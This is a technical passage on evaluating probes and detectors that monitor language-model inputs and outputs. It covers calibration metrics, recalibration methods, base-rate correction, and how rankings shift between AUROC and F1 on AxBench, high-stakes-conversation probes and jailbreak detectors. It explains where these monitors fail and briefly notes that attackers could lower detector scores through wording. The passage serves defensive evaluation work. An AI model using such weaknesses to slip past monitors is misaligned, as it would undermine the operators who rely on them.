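A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of positives against its average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Here all five lie below it, so the scores are too high throughout. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

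ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |share of positives in bin m − average score in bin m|

For the 200 texts, this is (100 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.35 + 50 × 0.21) / 200 ≈ 0.14.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, a known weakness that Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) mention in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. Suppose 65% of the texts that score 0.45 are positive, but only 35% of an equal number that score 0.55. A bin from 0.4 to 0.6 would show no gap because the two errors of 0.20 cancel out. Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE because each bin's share of positives varies by chance. With ten equally filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated detector would have an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 texts and 0.03 on 1,000.

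Two other measures need no bins. With pᵢ for the score of text i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the text is positive and 0 if it is negative, they are

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Log loss is the average of the cross-entropy loss that trains a logistic probe. Both measures reward separating the classes as well as calibration. If all texts in a bin have the same score s and a share o of them are positive, the bin's Brier score is

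(s − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the miscalibration, and the second is the uncertainty that remains because the bin contains both classes. The next table compares the detector with two alternatives. For the detector, it replaces each text's score with the average score in its bin.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own | 0.14 | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 for every text | 0 | 0.188 | 0.56 |
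| Each bin's share of positives | 0 | 0.098 | 0.31 |

### What a low ECE can hide

A detector that gives every text a score of 0.25, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an operator choose which texts to check. It has a better ECE than the original detector but ranks last on the Brier score and log loss.

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out that expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure how well an estimator separates a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, an estimator that always gives 0.5 has an ECE of 0. One that gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every incorrect one has an ECE of 0.25, even though any threshold between those two values separates the answers perfectly.

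Their alternative metric, EURO, measures the value of the decisions that the scores lead to. Let u be the value of rejecting an incorrect answer and 1 − u the value of accepting a correct one. The best rule is then to accept an answer if its probability of being correct exceeds u, and

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) · correct answers accepted + u · incorrect answers rejected] / [(1 − u) · all correct answers + u · all incorrect answers]

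When scores are averaged over u from 0 to 1, a perfect estimator gets 1, the 0.75/0.25 estimator gets 0.94 and the constant estimator gets 0.75. Because the constant estimator is useless and still gets 0.75, small differences in EURO matter more than they appear to.

The metrics also conflict on real data. For tool calls by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Subramani and colleagues compared a classifier trained on late-layer activations with a histogram method, which groups outputs into bins by the model's probability for them and replaces that probability with the share of correct answers in the bin. The histogram method had the lower calibration error, 0.028 against 0.063 on a smoothed version of ECE, but the classifier had the higher average EURO, 0.872 against 0.820. The histogram method tends to give scores close to the base rate, which keeps its calibration error low but makes the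 scores less useful for decisions.

When positives are rare, ECE can be almost zero while all the high scores are badly wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts are positive. The detector gives 200 texts a score of 0.95, but only 40 of these are positive. The other 99,800 texts score 0.001, and 60 of them are positive. The ECE is

0.002 × |0.20 − 0.95| + 0.998 × |0.0006 − 0.001| = 0.002

An operator who trusted the scores would expect 190 of the 200 alarms to be correct, but only 40 would be. When a probe is used to raise alarms, reporting the share of positives among the high-scoring texts, with a confidence interval, is therefore better than reporting an average over all traffic.

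### Why raw scores mislead

A difference-in-means score has no probability scale, because the length of its direction and the zero point of the activation space are both arbitrary. A logistic probe has one in principle, because it is trained to output accurate probabilities, but this training fails to produce them if the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples.

Suppose there are n training texts and d dimensions, with n no larger than d + 1. Unless the activations happen to line up in a special way, one can then solve

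w · xᵢ + b = +1 for each positive text and −1 for each negative text

because there are n equations and d + 1 unknowns. This works for any labels, even random ones. The solution classifies every training text correctly, and multiplying w and b by a factor k makes the scores more extreme without changing their order:

| k | Score of a positive training text | Average training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
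| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The loss keeps falling as k rises, so only early stopping or a penalty on large weights limits the probe's confidence. The probe makes mistakes on new texts, but its scores are still close to 0 or 1. This overconfidence can't be detected with AUROC, which is the same for every k.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They used 800 training examples, half of them correct, and activations with 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions from four models. Many of the probes' scores were practically 0 or 1, even though training included a penalty on large weights.

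On new questions in the same textbook style, the probes' AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 and their ECE was 0.19 to 0.27. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, ECE would equal the error rate, because each mistake would be off by 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probes' error rates were 26% to 36%, and ECE was about three quarters of the error rate for each of the four models. The probes were therefore nearly as overconfident as they would have been if every score were 0 or 1.

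The worst cases involved a single question about p-values, for which a probe on Llama-3-8B assigned a score of 1.000 to the wrong answer and 0.003 to the right one.

### Three ways to refit the scores

Recalibration fits a function that maps a probe's scores to probabilities, without changing the probe. This requires labelled texts that the probe was not trained on, because an overconfident probe may classify every training text correctly, which would make its extreme scores look justified.

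Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input. For a raw score z, such as a dot product or the value of a logistic probe before the sigmoid, the new score is

p = σ(a · z + b)

One chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the held-out texts. This also makes the new scores add up to the number of positives among those texts. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, the function has exactly the right form. With the negatives' mean at 0, the positives' mean at d and standard deviations of 1, the density ratio satisfies

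ln[f⁺(z) / f⁻(z)] = d · z − d²/2

which is a straight line in z. With unequal variances it is a curve, and Platt scaling can only approximate it.

Temperature scaling uses a single parameter, T:

p = σ(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0. It can correct overconfidence but not an offset, because a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5.

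Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the held-out texts by score and treats each as its own group, with its label, 0 or 1, as the group's value. Wherever a group's value is higher than the next group's, the method merges the two and gives the merged group the average of its labels. It repeats this until no such pair is left.

The next table shows the results of all three methods on the ten texts from the first section. Ten texts are far too few in practice, and the result should be tested on other texts.

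| Text | Concept present? | Raw score | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ransomware) | yes | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1 |
| B (mail server) | yes | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1 |
| C (past breach) | no | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| D (fake login page) | yes | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| E (stolen data) | yes | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| F (code review) | no | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0 |
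| G (firewall) | no | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0 |
| H (sorting function) | no | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0 |
| I (news summary) | no | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0 |
| J (pancake recipe) | no | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 |

Temperature scaling can't bring the pancake recipe below 0.5, because all ten raw scores are above 0.5. Platt scaling can, with a = 2.76 and b = −5.94. In isotonic regression, the output can't decrease as the raw score rises. Texts E, D and C, in order of increasing score, start with the values 1, 1 and 0, so D and C are merged and get their average, 0.5. This is still below E's value of 1, so E joins the group and all three texts get two thirds.

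Temperature scaling always preserves the ranking, and so does Platt scaling if the slope *a* is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), which recalibrates the confidence that models state in words, found a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task. A negative slope would mean that the detector ranked the held-out texts worse than chance, and the fitted map would reverse their order.

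Isotonic regression keeps the order but creates ties. On the ten texts it raises AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96, because C now ties with D and E instead of outscoring them, but this improvement comes from fitting and testing on the same data. The ties also remove operating points, because no threshold can now flag D without also flagging C and E. On real traffic, if 3% of harmless texts tie for the highest harmless score, an operator who wants a 1% false-positive rate must choose between 0% and 3%.

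The methods also need different amounts of data. Temperature scaling fits one number and Platt scaling fits two, but isotonic regression can fit a separate value for every group of scores. With few examples, isotonic regression tends to overfit, and it may give scores of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log loss infinite if even one positive text gets a 0.

A single calibration map for all texts can also be right on average but wrong for each kind of text. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore fits separate Platt maps to clusters of similar examples. This can correct errors that differ between domains, but each cluster needs enough labelled examples of its own.

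### Correcting for a different base rate

Researchers often train and recalibrate probes on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, although the concept may be rare in real traffic. The same score then means something different. If π₀ is the base rate in the original data, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a text with score s is positive:

p / (1 − p) = π₀ / (1 − π₀) × f⁺(s) / f⁻(s)

With a new base rate π₁ and unchanged densities, the odds are

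p′ / (1 − p′) = π₁ / (1 − π₁) × f⁺(s) / f⁻(s)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the densities:

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

For a probe calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 9 × 1/99 = 0.091, so the probability is 0.091 / 1.091, or about 0.08.

| Score on balanced data | Probability at 10% base rate | At 1% | At 0.01% |
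|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.1% | 91% | 9.1% |

The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score, which is −4.6 when the base rate changes from 50% to 1%. It therefore preserves the ranking and is equivalent to changing b in Platt scaling. If positives are scarce, one can fit a and b on a sample with many positives, then adjust b for the real base rate.

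The table also shows that a small change in an extreme score can greatly change the probability. At a 1% base rate, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 50% probability that the text is positive, and a score of 0.999 corresponds to 91%. In balanced data, only about one in a thousand texts that score 0.999 should be negative, so it takes thousands of such texts to check whether the score is accurate.

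The correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated and that only the proportions of the two classes have changed, while the distribution of scores within each class has not. If the test negatives were recipes and news summaries but real users also ask security questions, harmless texts will score high more often than they did in the test. Suppose a score of 0.9 becomes five times as common among harmless texts. The density ratio at that score falls from 9 to 1.8, and at a 1% base rate the probability is 1.8% instead of the 8.3% that the correction gives. The correction would also fail if attackers found wording that lowered their scores.

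Radharapu and colleagues found that a higher base rate made their probes underconfident. They trained linear probes to predict whether a language model acting as a judge had picked the better of two responses. The judges were right more often on RewardBench, a dataset the probes weren't trained on, than in the training data. Expected calibration error (ECE) for the six dense models was 0.067 to 0.190 on RewardBench, compared with 0.018 to 0.093 on data like the training set.

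Raising the probes' scores to account for the judges' higher accuracy would probably reduce these errors. For example, if a judge was right 70% of the time on the training data and 90% on the new data, a score of 0.80 would become 0.94. Some error might remain, because easier questions can change the scores within each class as well as the share of correct verdicts.

A method that always gives high confidence can appear well calibrated on such data. Verbalized confidence from one of the judges, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. A probe on the same model had an ECE of 0.190 on RewardBench and 0.135 on JudgeBench. Someone who tested only on RewardBench would have chosen the verbalized confidence, whose low error there depended on how easy the questions were.

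### How well recalibration works on probes

Mishra and colleagues split their test examples into two halves of 100, one for fitting Platt scaling and isotonic regression and the other for measuring ECE. They repeated the test with questions and answers that a language model had rewritten in three other styles. The probes themselves trained only on the textbook style. Averages over the four models were:

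| Writing style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling cut the mean ECE by 60%, and isotonic regression cut it by 31%. Mishra and colleagues regard an ECE below 0.05 as well calibrated, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and style reached that after Platt scaling. But this threshold is very strict for a test with 100 examples, because even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.07 to 0.10 by chance. The ECE of 0.086 for the textbook style may therefore be about as good as this test could show. The errors in the other three styles are too large for chance alone to explain.

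Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small sample. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation if every style had a sample of the same size, because the two methods did almost equally well on textbook questions. The pattern would make sense if the maps were fitted to textbook scores and didn't suit the scores in other styles, but the paper does not make clear whether each style had its own map.

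The scale of the scores changed with the style of wording. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial wording. AUROC changed much less, falling from 0.81 to between 0.68 and 0.73.

Platt scaling made the scores for the p-value question less extreme, but the wrong answer still scored far higher than the right one. The wrong answer's score fell from 1.000 to 0.795, while the right answer's rose from 0.003 to 0.249.

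The judge probes had much lower calibration errors without any recalibration step. Radharapu and colleagues trained them to minimise the Brier score, on data from two sets of 10,200 and 12,700 examples. The larger training sets may explain much of the difference from the medical probes, since a probe is less able to fit every label perfectly when it has more examples. The tasks, models and training objective also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. On JudgeBench, the probes' ECE rose only to between 0.048 and 0.135. For all six models, it was 0.048 to 0.128 lower there than the ECE of the judges' stated confidence.

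Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes in *From Signals to Transfer*. Their linear probes predicted whether a model's answer was correct, on seven datasets with about 800 training examples each. Some of the averages over models and datasets were:

| Input to the probe | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.208 |
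| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.154 |
| Entropy of the model's output | 0.583 | 0.326 |
| Distance from the activations of correct answers | 0.648 | 0.624 |

The averaged activations gave the best ranking, but internal variance gave the lowest expected calibration error. Internal variance is only three numbers. Two measure how much the activations differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the output. A probe with three inputs can't fit 800 arbitrary labels, which may be why it was less overconfident.

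Having few inputs did not guarantee a low ECE, however. Entropy is a single number, and its ECE was twice as high. The training procedure may be partly responsible. Srey and colleagues ended training when validation AUROC stopped improving. With a single input, AUROC is the same for every positive weight, so training could stop before the probe had learned the base rate.

When Srey and colleagues tested the probes on other datasets, ranking and calibration did not always change together. Inputs with a high AUROC were not necessarily the best calibrated, and some of the smaller sets of inputs had a comparatively stable ECE. A probe that is well calibrated on held-out data may therefore be poorly calibrated on a different dataset. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that recalibration on validation data carried over to test data, but the test data were of the same kind as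 the validation data.

### When an operator needs probabilities

Calibration matters if the operator wants to derive the threshold from costs. By the expected-cost formula, an alarm is worth raising if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging a text is about 0.001, so the scores need to be accurate around that value. If one text in 10,000 is positive but the scores are calibrated on balanced data, the detector with normally distributed scores would flag about 99% of harmless texts, compared with 1.6% if the scores were calibrated to the correct base rate.

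Probabilities also make it possible to combine detectors whose raw scores are on different scales. If two detectors are calibrated at the same base rate π, and their scores are independent within each class, the combined odds are

p / (1 − p) = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] × (1 − π) / π

At a 1% base rate, two scores of 0.083 combine to a probability of 45% if the probes are independent given the true label. Two probes on the same model are unlikely to be, because the same phrase can raise both scores, and combining them this way then counts the same evidence twice. Fitting a logistic regression to both scores on held-out texts avoids assuming independence.

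Estimating how common a concept is also requires probabilities or known error rates. The average of calibrated scores equals the base rate only if the calibration holds for the traffic being measured. If the same normally distributed scores were calibrated on balanced data, their average on traffic with 1% positives would be about 23%.

An alternative is to count alarms at one threshold. If a share q of all texts raise an alarm, then

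π = (q − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

With 37% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and alarms on 1.36% of texts, this calculation gives a base rate of 1%. It doesn't require calibrated scores, but it is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the actual false-positive rate were 1.2%, alarms would rise to 1.56% of texts, and the same calculation, still assuming 1%, would give a base rate of about 1.6%.

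An operator who only wants to limit false alarms doesn't need probabilities, because the guarantee for a threshold set from ranked negative scores holds for any distribution of scores, as Gao notes. Platt scaling with a positive a would move the threshold and the scores together, so the same texts would raise an alarm. Isotonic regression could make detection worse by giving different raw scores near the threshold the same value. It is therefore better to set the threshold on the raw scores and use the recalibrated ones only where a decision needs a probability.

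## How the choice of metric changes the ranking of methods

Changing the metric usually leaves the weak detectors at the bottom of the ranking but reorders those near the top, which are the ones an operator is choosing between. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, reports both AUROC and F1 for many methods on the same concepts, which makes it a useful test. At one layer, the method with the highest AUROC ranks fifth of nine on F1 when positives are rare.

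### Twelve detectors on 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues tested detectors at layers 10 and 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer and about 72 test texts for each concept. Unlike the training data, the test texts include hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a concept such as roots in mathematics, a hard negative could mention the roots of a plant. A language model found the words and wrote these texts.

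Besides difference-in-means and a linear probe, the benchmark covers these detectors:

- ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it.
- The supervised steering vector is trained only to make the model produce positive responses, and its dot product with the activations then serves as a score.
- The prompted judge is GPT-4o mini, which reads the text and rates the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2.
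- The bag-of-words classifier is a logistic regression on word counts.
- The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to break activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The detector uses the feature whose automatic label matches the concept. A variant picks the feature with the highest AUROC on the training texts.
- LAT and PCA use the main direction of variation, LAT among differences between pairs of activations and PCA among the positive examples.
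- Two gradient methods score each token by its influence on a separate classifier.

The mean AUROCs over concepts were:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
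| Prompted judge | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
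| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 |
| Input × gradients | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 |

The first three methods do not differ significantly from one another. The last one ranks texts in the wrong order so consistently that reversing its scores would give an average AUROC of 0.754, higher than LAT's.

### F1 when positives are rare

Wu and colleagues also computed F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for nine of the methods. They used both the balanced test and a version with 3,600 added negatives per concept, which lowers the base rate to about 1%. Each cell gives the balanced value first and the imbalanced value second.

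| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.934 / 0.739 | 0.947 / 0.764 | 0.939 / 0.789 | 0.885 / 0.639 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.918 / 0.711 | 0.926 / 0.789 | 0.921 / 0.750 | 0.901 / 0.731 |
| Linear probe | 0.908 / 0.675 | 0.915 / 0.689 | 0.908 / 0.728 | 0.906 / 0.676 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.899 / 0.596 | 0.922 / 0.687 | 0.872 / 0.529 | 0.825 / 0.221 |
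| Bag of words | 0.881 / 0.529 | 0.902 / 0.557 | 0.880 / 0.518 | 0.882 / 0.519 |
| Prompted judge | 0.854 / 0.444 | 0.863 / 0.488 | 0.888 / 0.478 | 0.889 / 0.495 |
| LAT | 0.778 / 0.183 | 0.825 / 0.342 | 0.700 / 0.074 | 0.784 / 0.270 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.765 / 0.281 | 0.776 / 0.322 | 0.702 / 0.239 | 0.715 / 0.272 |
| PCA | 0.770 / 0.163 | 0.749 / 0.133 | 0.695 / 0.038 | 0.735 / 0.120 |

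At layer 31 of the larger model, the prompted judge has the highest AUROC (0.943), just ahead of the linear probe. It ranks third on balanced F1 and fifth on imbalanced F1, where even the word-count classifier beats it. ReFT-r1 has a much lower AUROC than the judge (0.869) but a higher imbalanced F1 (0.639, against the judge's 0.495). The steering vector drops even further than the judge, with an AUROC nearly 0.2 higher than the SAE's but a lower imbalanced F1.

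Wu and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods does not change substantially between the balanced and imbalanced tests. Spearman's rank correlation allows a check. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. For AUROC and imbalanced F1 at layer 31, d is 4 for the judge, 2 for each of four other methods, and 0 for the rest. The squares add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/720 = 0.73. The published numbers give these correlations:

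| Layer | Balanced and imbalanced F1 | AUROC and balanced F1 | AUROC and imbalanced F1 | AUROC and imbalanced F1, top six methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The first column supports the conclusion at three of the four layers. But much of the agreement comes from LAT, the SAE and PCA, which do badly by every metric. A benchmark with far fewer than 500 concepts would be enough to reject a detector with an AUROC of 0.56. The last column leaves these three methods out, and there AUROC and imbalanced F1 agree moderately at two layers and weakly at one. With only six methods, each correlation is rough, and a large change in one method's rank, such as the judge's, can account for most of the drop.

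The measured advantage of activations over plain word counts also depends on the metric. The average AUROC of difference-in-means is only 0.03 higher than that of the word-count classifier, but its average imbalanced F1 is 0.21 higher (0.75 versus 0.53). Someone who saw only the AUROCs might reasonably decide that the activations weren't worth using.

### What the protocol contributes

The judge falls in the ranking partly because it has only three possible ratings. This gives it two useful thresholds, so its ROC curve has only two points between the corners. Suppose a judge gives a 2 to 75% of positives and 1.3% of negatives, and at least a 1 to 95% of positives and 20% of negatives. Its AUROC is 0.94. On balanced data the better threshold is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.88. With 36 positives and 3,636 negatives, only the stricter threshold is useful. It catches 27 positives, raises 47 false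 alarms and gives an F1 of 0.49. These invented rates produce values close to all three of the real judge's results at layer 31. A detector with continuous scores could avoid some of the 47 false alarms by raising its threshold further, but the judge has no rating above 2. Asking the judge for a score from 0 to 100, or using the probability it assigns to each rating, might have improved its ranking without changing the model.

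Continuous scores can also cluster at or near zero. ReFT-r1 sets negative dot products to zero, and its training pushes most token scores towards zero. If a detector gave every negative and a quarter of the positives a score of zero, and scored the other positives above zero, its AUROC would be 0.875. Its F1 could reach 0.86 at any base rate, because a threshold just above zero would catch three quarters of the positives with no false positives. A similar pattern may explain why ReFT-r1 does better on imbalanced F1 than its AUROC at layer 31 would suggest.

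The thresholds were chosen to maximise F1 on the test texts themselves. This inflates every method's F1, but the judge's least, because the judge allows so few thresholds. It also means that no method can score below 0.667 on the balanced test, where half the texts are positive, because a threshold low enough to flag every text gives that F1. PCA's 0.695 at layer 20 of the larger model is therefore barely better than flagging everything. When positives are rare, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.02, so the imbalanced test separates weak methods that look alike on balanced data, such as LAT and the SAE at that layer.

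Wu and colleagues also rescale each method's scores so that the lowest score for a concept in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This keeps the order of the texts, so it affects neither AUROC nor the best achievable F1. But an operator cannot rescale this way in deployment, because the lowest and highest scores in future traffic are unknown. The published F1 values are the highest achievable at any threshold, so an operator who had to fix the threshold in advance would do worse.

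Imbalanced F1 is in effect a test at low false-positive rates. With 36 positives, an F1 of F is possible only if the number of false alarms is at most

72 · (1/F − 1)

The 0.731 of difference-in-means corresponds to 26 false positives among 3,636 negatives, or a false-positive rate of 0.7%. The balanced test can't measure performance in this range because it has about 36 negatives per concept, so a single false positive is already a rate of nearly 3%. Averaging over 500 concepts makes the results more precise, but a threshold at the highest of 36 negative scores still has an expected false-positive rate of 1/37, or 2.7%. With the 3,600 added negatives, one could have measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate directly.

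The added negatives may also be easier than the original ones. Hard negatives have to be written for one concept at a time, so most of the 3,600 are probably ordinary responses. At this base rate, a detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.94 would have a best F1 of about 0.39, but difference-in-means reaches 0.75. Either the positives' scores vary widely, with many far above any negative, or the extra negatives are easy to reject. In the second case, the ranking changes partly because the test data changed, not only because the metric did.

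Two other choices could affect the ranking of methods. Wu and colleagues tuned the trained detection methods by AUROC on ten of the concepts, and tuning by F1 might have favoured other settings. The paper also defines a text's score as the maximum over its tokens in one place and as the mean in another. For the cyber-misuse probes described earlier, the choice between maximum and mean determined whether a probe missed nearly all attacks in long prompts.

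The ranking changes far more when methods are scored on steering instead of detection. The benchmark also rates, from 0 to 2, how well each method steers a model to include the concept in its answers. Prompting ranks first with 0.89. Among the methods that also detect concepts from activations, ReFT-r1 ranks highest with 0.54. Difference-in-means scores 0.24, and the linear probe, which ranks second of twelve at detection by average AUROC, scores 0.10. Choosing the SAE feature by AUROC raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score.

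### Probes against language models on high-stakes conversations

In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, a stricter metric raised a prompted model's rank instead of lowering it. They trained six types of probe on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, and compared them with Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some of these models as classifiers on the same data and only prompted others.

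The attention and softmax probes, which weight some tokens more than others, had mean AUROCs above 0.91 over six test datasets. They beat all the language models with 1 billion parameters, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and the prompted Llama-3.1-8B. Only the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted models did better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes still beat the smallest models and the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but the prompted Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probes. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

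Prompting may have fared so differently in the two studies because of how it was scored. McKenzie and colleagues gave each prompted model two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared their probabilities under the model. This produces a continuous score, so the operator can make the threshold as strict as they like. The two studies also used different models, concepts and data, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

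The probes' 43% is not a sign of unusually bad scores. Normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.92 would give 37%. But the measurement is less exact than it looks, because several of the test datasets are small. Each is half positive and half negative:

| Test dataset | Texts | Negatives | False alarms allowed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 2,984 | 1,492 | 14 |
| Aya Redteaming | 1,513 | about 756 | 7 |
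| ToolACE | 734 | 367 | 3 |
| MT Samples | 604 | 302 | 3 |
| Mental Health | 540 | 270 | 2 |
| MTS Dialog | 86 | 43 | 0 |

Four of the six thresholds depend on at most four negative texts. The error bars cover differences between three training runs but not the choice of test texts, so they understate the uncertainty. The ROC curves show the same pattern on the largest dataset, which has the most negatives. The two probes beat the fine-tuned models overall, but at low false-positive rates both groups are well behind the prompted baseline.

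The ranking also changed between datasets even when the metric stayed the same. On Aya Redteaming, the probes did better than every language model except the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but on Mental Health they did worse than nearly all the language models. Among the probes, the attention probe had the highest mean AUROC on the development data, and the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the test data. The gap was small both times, so either would have been a reasonable choice.

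Which ranking matters depends on how the detector will be used. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest that a probe could be a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where its recall is much higher. For that use, the fact that a probe needs only about a millionth of a language model's compute matters more than which method leads at a 1% false-positive rate.

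### Jailbreak detectors at 5% and 1%

The ranking of the jailbreak detectors tested by Tehabsim and colleagues changes as the threshold becomes stricter. For each chat model, the next table lists the best of the five detectors on each of three metrics, averaged over the twelve attack families. The last two columns give the rank correlation between AUROC and recall at each setting, calculated from the published averages.

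| Model | Highest AUROC | Highest recall, 5% setting | Highest recall, 1% setting | ρ, AUROC and 5% | ρ, AUROC and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Logistic probe, 0.950 | Logistic probe, 71% | Logistic probe, 36% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3 | MTK, 0.962 | MTK, 74% | Logistic probe, 42% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mistral | MTK, 0.943 | MTK, 61% | Logistic probe, 29% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Vicuna | HiddenDetect, 0.930 | MTK, 55% | MTK, 37% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

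With five detectors, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers the rank correlation to 0.9, so AUROC predicted the order at the 5% setting about as well as could be expected. At the 1% setting, AUROC was a poor predictor of which detector would perform best on three of the four models.

On Llama-3, MTK has the best AUROC and leads at the 5% setting, with 74% recall against the logistic probe's 68%. At the 1% setting, MTK's recall falls to 17% and the probe's to 42%. A looser threshold doesn't explain the probe's lead there, since it raised 2 false alarms on 500 harmless prompts and MTK raised 3. The two ROC curves must therefore cross between the two settings.

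Some of the difference could still be due to chance, because each threshold was set using about 1,000 harmless prompts, and a 1% false-positive rate allows only ten of them to score above it. For normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.92, this gives recall a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points. Averaging over twelve families does not reduce this error, because all the families share one threshold. If the errors of two detectors are independent, the gap in recall between them should exceed about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap on Llama-3 is 24 points, but the 13-point gap on Mistral is borderline.

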